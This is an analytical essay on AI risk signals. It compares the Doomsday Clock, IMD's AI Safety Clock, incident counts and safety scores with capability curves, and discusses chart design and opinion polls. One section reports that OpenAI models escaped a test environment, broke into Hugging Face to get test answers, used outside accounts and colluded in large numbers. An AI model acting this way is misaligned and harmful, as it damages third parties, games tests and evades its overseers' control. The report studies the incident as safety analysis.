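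A year later, in the Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025), the board added that AI had increased the risk of terrorists or governments designing biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. It also cited reports of AI choosing military targets in Ukraine and Gaza. It called the idea that AI could itself become an existential threat "highly speculative", but expected the dangers to grow with each generation of models. Dombovari's *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025) reports that board member Herb Lin, who spoke about technology at that year's announcement, focused on weapons and disinformation.

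AI was more prominent in the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The board named it in the opening paragraph, which it had not done in 2025, and mentioned it in two of its four recommendations. A paragraph devoted to AI, about 130 words or roughly a tenth of the statement, covers unreliable language models, military use, disinformation and the Trump administration's decision to revoke an order on AI safety. The board raised AI-designed pathogens separately, under biological threats. Six of the nine paragraphs in a longer supplement, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), mention AI.

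The board dropped the phrase "highly speculative" in 2026 without saying whether it had changed its mind. The supplement also repeats word for word a sentence from the year before about what the head of US Strategic Command "recently stated" on AI and nuclear decisions. Comparing the statements therefore does not reliably show what the board thinks has changed.

The Doomsday Clock statements hardly mention loss of control, the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most. In 2024 the board warned against putting AI in charge of important physical systems, and in 2026 it warned against relying too heavily on "black-box" systems in nuclear command. Both warnings concern bad decisions by people. Neither of the 2026 texts discusses an AI system escaping its developer's control.

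The board may give this danger more attention next time. In September 2026 its chair, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, called AI an "extremely urgent threat" and compared it to the Manhattan Project, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026). But the board set the current time in January, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI rated Astra "Critical". An "85 seconds" label beside a capability curve from December 2026 would therefore show a judgement made before most of the year's AI news.

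### Why no share of the four seconds belongs to AI

The simplest way to divide up the 2026 move would be to assume that each threat contributed some number of seconds:

nuclear + climate + biological + AI + everything else = 4 seconds

The clock's four-second move combines five unknown contributions, so AI's share cannot be calculated from it. AI could account for none of the four seconds, all of them, or even six if the board thought that something else had improved by two. The board attributed the move to a "failure of leadership", which made all of the threats worse.

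Adding up seconds may be the wrong approach, because the board often describes AI as making other dangers worse. Suppose that nuclear danger doubles from 10 to 20 on some invented scale, and that AI-generated disinformation, which previously had no effect, now increases every danger by half. Total danger rises from 10 to 30 (20 × 1.5). The nuclear change alone would have added 10, and AI alone would have added 5. The remaining 5 exists only because both changes happened together, so any way of dividing it between them is arbitrary.

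The board's reasoning makes AI's share even harder to define. In 2024 it gave the example of connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button. It concluded that this would threaten humanity's existence, but that the threat would come from nuclear weapons, not AI. On that view, even a nuclear war started by an AI system would count as a nuclear danger rather than an AI danger.

The amount of text the board gives a topic is not a guide to how serious a threat the board considers it. In 2026 the board gave the rise of autocracy a paragraph nearly as long as AI's, while stating that autocracy "is not in itself an existential threat". Nuclear weapons and climate change each got two paragraphs.

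Coverage of the 2026 Doomsday Clock emphasised different threats. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) put "unregulated AI" and "mirror life" (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) in its headline but began with nuclear weapons. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) put AI first in its headline, ahead of climate change and nuclear war. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) emphasised the coming end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. In November the former Canadian politician Charlie Angus used the same 85 seconds to warn of a third world war, in *85 Seconds to Disaster* (Angus, 2026). All of them quoted the time correctly, but their readers would have formed different ideas of what it measures.

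### A scale with little room left

The Clock has moved 27 times since 1947. The table compares its recent settings with its first two moves.

| Year | Before | After | Share of remaining time removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes | 57% |
| 1953 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 33% |
| 2017 | 3 minutes | 150 seconds | 17% |
| 2018 | 150 seconds | 120 seconds | 20% |
| 2020 | 120 seconds | 100 seconds | 17% |
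| 2023 | 100 seconds | 90 seconds | 10% |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 0% |
| 2025 | 90 seconds | 89 seconds | 1% |
| 2026 | 89 seconds | 85 seconds | 4% |

Until 2017 the board had never moved the hand by less than a full minute. It can no longer repeat the four-minute forward move it made in 1949, because that would take the hand past midnight. Moving it forward one minute would leave 25 seconds and give the board little room to respond if the following year were worse.

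The lack of room only partly explains why the moves have become so small. The 1953 move took off a third of the remaining time. Doing the same now would take off 28 seconds and still leave 57. Smaller steps may be sensible if the dangers have grown only slightly, but nobody outside the board can tell whether it moved the hand by one second because little had changed or because it wanted to save room for later moves.

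The Bulletin answers that small moves matter more near midnight. In 2025 the board wrote that readers should take even a single second as a sign of extreme danger, which makes the size of a move almost irrelevant. *Doomsday Clock at 90 seconds to midnight amid nuclear and AI threats* (Suliman, 2024) reports that the Bulletin also insisted that leaving the hands at 90 seconds did not mean the world was stable. If a one-second move and no move both mean extreme danger, the public learns little from the difference between them.

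The original drawing also had no room for settings more than 15 minutes from midnight, so when the Cold War ended in 1991 and the directors chose 17 minutes, the hand had to go outside the part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn.

### Subjectivity, mixed threats and fatigue

The psychologist Steven Pinker has called the Clock a political stunt with no objective basis. He points out that it was set further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis (seven minutes), than in the much calmer 2007 (five minutes).

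The Bulletin did not move the Clock during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. In an explanation reprinted by Middle East Transparent, it says the editors knew too little about what was happening or how the crisis would end. The United States and the Soviet Union then installed a hotline and signed a test-ban treaty, and in 1963 the Bulletin moved the Clock back to 12 minutes to midnight. Rabinowitch had also written that he meant the Clock to reflect basic changes in the level of danger, not the ups and downs of international politics.

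That is a fair defence of a symbol that moves by minutes every few years. It works less well for a one-second move, which implies that the board can detect very small changes. The defence also means the Clock would be of little use in a sudden AI emergency, because the board would probably wait to find out what had happened, and the public would hear its verdict the following January.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, objected in 2016 to the Clock's "grab bag of threats", which he thought could leave people paralysed. The steps that would reduce the danger from AI may have nothing to do with those that would prevent a nuclear war. The Bulletin partly meets this objection by publishing recommendations for each threat. In 2026, for example, it asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command. But most people see only the Clock's time and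 not the statement that contains the recommendations.

Another worry is that repeated warnings cause fatigue. National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75* summarises the complaint as "If everything's a crisis, then nothing's a crisis." Every January from 2020 to 2026, the Bulletin's announcement put the hands as close to midnight as they had ever been, or closer. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current president, replies that the Clock is a metaphor and a call to action, and that people still have time to fix problems they created. In 2025, Holz said its purpose was to start a global conversation.

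If the Clock is meant to start a conversation, judging it as a measuring instrument would be unfair. Its value would then depend on whether the conversation happens and does any good, but there is very little research on how the Clock affects what people believe or do.

The usual evidence for the Doomsday Clock's influence is its fame. The Bulletin's history of the Clock lists references to it in an Iron Maiden song, the graphic novel *Watchmen*, a *Trivial Pursuit* question and a television drama in which the US secretary of state lobbies the Bulletin not to move the hands. The Bulletin has also reported that the Clock draws more daily visitors than anything else on its website. This evidence shows that people notice the Clock, but not that anyone worries more after the hands move, writes to a politician or learns anything about AI.

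The yearly announcement seems to get press coverage whether or not the Clock moves. In 2024 the hands stayed where they were, but the Washington Post story by Suliman still had nuclear and AI threats in its headline. A useful study would randomly assign people to see the same statement with or without the Clock and ask them a week later which dangers it was about. Repeating the study over several years with people who had seen earlier announcements would help test for fatigue.

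### A clock for AI alone

IMD, a Swiss business school, launched an AI Safety Clock in September 2024. Midnight represents the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could do significant harm, so the clock avoids the Doomsday Clock's problem of mixing AI with other threats. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* defines uncontrolled artificial general intelligence as highly capable AI that acts without human oversight and can affect the physical world. IMD chose a clock because it thought the Doomsday Clock had raised awareness of nuclear risks.

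The team assesses AI's sophistication (how well it reasons), autonomy (how well it works without people) and execution (how well it can act in the physical world). It also considers laws and companies' safety policies, which can slow the clock or turn it back. A private dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. Staff combine this information with their own research and expert opinions to set the number of minutes to midnight.

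IMD's clock started at 29 minutes to midnight, and IMD had moved it to 24 by May 2025. IMD (2025) announced a move to 20 that September. IMD (2026) moved it to 18 in March 2026, and it was still there that September.

This looks more like measurement than the Doomsday Clock does, but IMD does not publish scores for the three qualities, their weights, or a rule for converting them into minutes. It says it "aspires" to quantify them. The team uses thousands of news feeds, but nobody else can repeat the result without knowing how it uses them. Relying on these feeds could also make the clock depend on the amount of news coverage, as incident counts do.

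The readings are hard to reconcile with IMD's own account of events. The clock advanced nine minutes in its first 12 months, or 0.75 minutes a month, and two minutes in the next six, or 0.33 a month. Taken literally, these readings mean that the danger grew less than half as fast from September 2025 to March 2026 as it had before. Yet IMD described the pace of new models since October as "relentless" and reported that agents had gone from experiments to ordinary business use. The EU's new AI law may have offset some of this, but IMD gives no figure for its effect.

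IMD's reasons for the March move also include many that have little to do with uncontrolled AI. Besides the use of AI in weapons, they cover chip deals, 4,000 job cuts at the payments company Block, and the risk that automation poses to women's jobs. Several other reasons are new models and their benchmark results, so the clock partly repeats what the capability curves already show.

IMD wrote in March that its clock's next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds. One sign it would watch for was models coordinating with other AI systems. Something like this had happened by July. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) how hundreds of agents colluded in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The clock did not move in the next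 two months. IMD may have decided that the episode fell short of a threshold, or may not have finished its next review. Outsiders cannot tell which, because IMD has not defined the thresholds.

IMD's clock therefore has a clearer subject than the Doomsday Clock, but it is not a better measurement. People who see both clocks may also think that AI, at 18 minutes to midnight, is much less urgent than the world's dangers as a whole, at 85 seconds. This comparison is meaningless because the two scales share only the image of a clock.

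### The two clocks against the three tests

Both clocks fail on measurability. Their settings are public, but a second board with the same evidence would have no way to arrive at the Bulletin's 85 seconds, and a second team could not arrive at IMD's 18 minutes. The Bulletin does not claim that its setting can be reproduced. IMD says its approach is more rigorous than the predictions of individual experts, but this is difficult to check without its data.

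The Doomsday Clock does better on credibility. AI companies have no say in setting it, and the board includes people with long experience of nuclear weapons and public policy. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Comment on Doomsday Clock at 2 Minutes to Midnight* (2018), the head of the Cambridge centre welcomed that year's move as a high-profile warning. But PBS called the Bulletin an advocacy group, and in its 2026 statement the board asked Congress to repudiate "President Trump's war on renewable energy". Supporters of the president who disagree with the board about renewable energy have an easy reason to ignore what it writes about AI. IMD has a commercial reason to keep AI in the news because it sells AI courses to executives, which it promotes on the same page as its clock.

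The Doomsday Clock is probably the most salient of the five signals. The science writer Charles Mann once asked whether "any human heart" had "ever been profoundly stirred by a graph". With a clock, readers can tell without explanation that closer to midnight is worse. However, someone who saw the headline might remember a week later that the world was closer to disaster but not that AI had anything to do with it. IMD's clock is clearly about AI, but it has had two years to become known, while the Doomsday Clock has had nearly 80. Even the name "Doomsday Clock" took time to catch on. According to National Geographic, newspapers did not use it until 1968.

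The Bulletin could make the Clock more informative about AI without changing the clock face. It already asks its experts whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. If each expert answered separately for nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI, the Bulletin could print the totals under the clock. A line such as "AI: 15 of 18 experts say worse" would still be opinion, but readers could compare it from year to year, and newspapers would no longer have to guess why the hand had moved.

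## Putting a harm indicator beside a capability curve

A newspaper could print any of the five signals next to a capability curve, and its choice would largely determine what readers concluded. For 2025, the latest year with a full incident count, it could use METR's time horizon to represent capability and pair it with the incident count, the best score in the AI Safety Index or the Doomsday Clock setting.

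How much the time horizon grew that year depends on how quickly it was doubling. A quantity that doubles every d months grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ d)

METR's March 2025 estimate of a seven-month doubling time implies growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. AISI's later estimate of 4.2 months, based on METR's software tasks, implies a factor of 7.2.

| Series | Earlier value | Later value | Change |
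|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 1 (start of 2025) | 3.3 to 7.2 (end of 2025) | up 230% to 620% |
| AI Incident Database | 233 incidents (2024) | 362 incidents (2025) | up 55% |
| Best AI Safety Index score | 2.64, a C+ (July 2025) | 2.67, a C+ (December 2025) | up 1% |
| Doomsday Clock | 89 seconds (January 2025) | 85 seconds (January 2026) | 4% closer |

Recorded incidents grew by a smaller percentage than the length of the tasks on METR's curve. Showing the two together can make harm appear to be growing much more slowly than ability, but the figures don't establish that. Nobody knows how many extra incidents to expect from a doubling of the time horizon, so we can't call the increase small or large for the ability gained.

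Using a different capability curve also reverses the comparison. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or 16% in 15 months. Beside that curve, a 55% rise in incidents in 12 months makes harm appear to be growing faster than capability. But Epoch chose the numbers on its scale, so a percentage change in the index is no more meaningful than a percentage change in degrees Celsius.

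The best safety score suggests that the reviewers saw little improvement at Anthropic, the top company. But any grade will look flat beside a capability curve that at least triples in a year, because the grading scale stops at 4.3. Even a perfect score would be only 63% above the best one from July 2025. The chart would therefore suggest that protection is standing still while ability grows, even if protection were improving.

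The best score also leaves out the other companies. Seven companies appear in all of the Future of Life Institute's last three editions. Their average rose from 1.40 in July 2025 to 1.64 in December, then fell to 1.47 in July 2026. A chart of this average would show protection improving during 2025 and declining afterwards, although changes in the panel and the method probably explain part of both the rise and the fall.

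The board that sets the Doomsday Clock judged that the world had become more dangerous. Printing the Clock's setting under a chart of AI's abilities implies that AI is the reason, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also cited three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers and a record level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

### How the drawing changes the story

On a chart with two vertical axes, the designer decides how alarming each line looks by choosing the range of its axis. If the axis for incidents runs from 0 to 400, the line rises from 58% of the chart's height to 91%. If it runs from 0 to 4,000, the same line rises from 6% to 9%. The point where the incident line crosses the capability line also depends entirely on the two ranges, though readers may attach great importance to it. Placing the lines in separate panels, one above the other with the same dates along the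 bottom, avoids these false crossings.

An axis that doesn't start at zero can exaggerate a small change. The Doomsday Clock's move from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight would turn the minute hand of a real clock by 0.4 degrees, too little to notice. On a bar chart whose axis starts at 80 seconds, the same move would shorten the bar by 44%. *Truncating bar graphs persistently misleads viewers* (Yang et al., 2021) found in a series of experiments that people judged differences to be larger when the axis was cut this way. An explicit warning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

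A designer can remove the second axis by setting every series to 100 at the start. By the end of 2025, the time horizon would be at 330 or more, incidents at 155 and the best safety score at 101. The Clock would be at 96, and a reader could easily mistake the drop for good news. The method only works for quantities with a true zero, which rules out Epoch's index. The results also depend heavily on the starting year's figure. For example, the 2025 incident total is 2.9 times the figure first published for 2023, but only about 2.4 times the revised one.

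The choice of scale also affects how the two lines compare. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear scale and equal multiples on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. If both series start at 100, and incidents rise to 155 while the time horizon rises to 330, the incident line rises about a quarter as much as the capability line on a linear scale (55 ÷ 230) and more than a third as much on a logarithmic scale (log 1.55 ÷ log 3.3).

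The logarithmic version is better for comparing growth rates, but many people misread it. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano and colleagues showed Americans the same death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the linear graph could say which of two weeks had more deaths, compared with about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The scale also affected how worried they were and which policies they preferred. A newspaper would therefore do better with a linear scale, even though it makes the early years of a steep curve look flat and the latest growth look sudden.

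Uncertainty bands can mislead if they cover the wrong kind of error. Treating incidents as random events gives the 2025 total of 362 a 95% range of about 325 to 399 (362 ± 1.96 × √362). Later additions have already brought that total to about 400, and the range doesn't account for harms that never reach the database. On METR's curve, a systematic error in the human timings would move every point up or down together and leave the growth rate unchanged, so wide bands around each point would make the trend look more doubtful than it is.

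Ranges seem to reduce readers' trust less than designers who leave them out may fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in which giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly.

The last point on an incident chart is always provisional, so it would help to draw it as a hollow dot with a note that the count will probably rise. Published charts can also lag. In March 2026, the chart in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) still ended in 2024, with the next update due in May. Beside an up-to-date capability curve, it would have had no incident data for more than a year of new models.

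Switching from a total to a rate can reverse the direction of a harm indicator's line. Trout and colleagues' incident index nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, while their ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. Beside the same capability curve, the total makes AI look increasingly out of control, while the ratio makes it look increasingly safe. Neither corresponds directly to the curve, which tracks the best models, whereas harm depends on how people use all models.

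### What risk messages do to people's opinions

The best experimental evidence on AI risk messages comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read the headlines and opening text of five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

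Reading five alarming headlines in a row about survival raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment found a rise of 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

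Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, the headlines about survival also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the closest result to a distraction effect, but it was borderline after correction, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

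This finding offers some reassurance to an editor who wants to print a Doomsday Clock or a dangerous-capability result next to a count of scams and wrongful arrests, since the warning about catastrophe probably won't make readers care less about the scams. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open whether existential warnings affect institutions by diverting funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

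These participants read headlines, not charts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also used text, randomly assigning AI experts to read one of four passages that ranged from a vivid near-future scenario to a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. A chart might have less effect than a headline because it takes effort to read, or more effect because it looks like evidence rather than opinion.

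A direct test of a paired chart would randomly show people a capability curve alone, a harm chart alone, or both together, and question them straight away and again some weeks later. It would need to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly

n = 16 ÷ δ²

people, where δ is the effect measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is plausible for a single chart, would take about 1,600 people per group, or 4,800 in all.

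### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some campaigners would say that effort spent on charts is misplaced, because one vivid event does more to change minds than any series of figures. They would probably choose the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 as their example.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and tools, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their hacking ability.

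The test environment was not supposed to give the models internet access, but they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI's security staff noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack by the time the two teams made contact. OpenAI found no sign that the models were pursuing anything except a solution to the test. It later said that the models had also used four accounts on other online services, and that it had deactivated the prototype. It asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to assess the models' behaviour independently.

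The story reached a general audience within a day. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) added that the models had "launched their own hack of other company". In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue praised OpenAI's cooperation and called the incident "possibly the first of its kind". *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls from others in the industry for a fuller account of the incident.

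OpenAI paused some of its training. It also tightened its internal controls, which slowed its research somewhat. The legal response was more limited, because California's AI safety act did not cover the break-in and the state's November lawsuit concerned other incidents.

None of the three harm series in the table could have shown the episode at the time. The latest Clock setting and the evidence for the latest AI Safety Index came before the episode, and one more entry in the AI Incident Database would raise a yearly total of 362 by less than 0.3%.

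OpenAI's own announcement contained a better pairing. Next to its account of the break-in, the company published an AISI chart of how well recent models can hack simulated networks. It wrote that the incident implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Readers could compare the models' hacking ability on the chart and see from the incident that this ability also worked outside a test.

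### What focus groups and polls found

The opinion research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk that summer. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as evidence that catastrophic risks were real. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

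For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Several compared it to films like *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, much as people once understood the ozone hole through science fiction.

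That supports the case for vivid events, but it is weak evidence. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and by replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with a more successful one about dehumanisation, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the break-in. A focus group also makes people listen to a story that most of them had missed when it was in the news.

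Polls are a better guide to how the wider public reacted, but Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI cover only one point in time. Quinnipiac University asked the same question about harm before and after the break-in. Its March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that Americans' views of AI were already souring. In its next poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

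Two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys provide a baseline for public concern before OpenAI's disclosure. *AI Topline* (2026) reported that 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, based on a survey of 1,330 people in February and March. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 39%, based on a survey of 1,320 people that ended on 19 July, two days before the disclosure. The three-point drop could easily be chance, but it makes it less likely that concern was already rising quickly before the story broke.

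In September, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The rise could be chance, since the margin of error was three points in each direction. Even if it was real, events other than the break-in could explain it. A researcher had just left Anthropic over AI's danger to humanity, and 69% of respondents had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

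Opinion has moved more over longer periods. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of this change probably comes from concerns about jobs, data centres and schools, and little of it from any single event.

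A careless chart of public concern would exaggerate short-term changes. In a Reuters poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of respondents were negative about AI, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). The figure was 53% in a Quinnipiac poll ten days later and 57% in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. Plotted as one line, these results would show negative views rising by 18 points in about a month. But half of Reuters' respondents were unsure or did not answer, while almost everyone in the October poll called AI either good or bad for society. Differences in the wording and the available answers could account for the whole increase.

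The polls also suggest that concern was widespread, whether or not the break-in added to it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) put the share who thought so at 64%. For a public that is already worried, a figure that shows whether the danger is growing or shrinking may be more useful than another reason to worry.

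### Whether to wait for an event

The best argument for using vivid events is that they make the risk seem plausible. A story about something that happened can convince people who dismiss a forecast, and a yearly count of incidents doesn't tell such a story. But the national polls show no clear jump after the break-in, perhaps because many people never heard about it or soon forgot it, much as concern about global warming faded after the drought of 1988.

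One event also cannot show a trend. OpenAI wrote that it expected attacks by AI agents to become more common, but without a rate of escapes per hour of testing, nobody can tell whether July's break-in was a chance event or the start of a trend.

A more serious objection is that a warning which depends on an event comes only after something has gone wrong, which would be too late for an engineered epidemic. The break-in is a poor guide to that kind of danger because Hugging Face contained it and OpenAI reported no injuries. Like the ozone hole, it revealed a failed protection before most of the possible damage was done, but a small failure may not come before a large one, and the company responsible may not announce it. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI named its own models, so the episode does not show what OpenAI would have done about a break-in that no victim had noticed.

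Governments may not need to wait until the public is frightened before they act. In the first round of focus groups, before the script mentioned the break-in, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Compulsory reports of failed safeguards would reveal more near misses while they are still minor. An editor could then mark each one on the capability curve at its date, with a few words about what the model did, so readers could see the events and the trend together.
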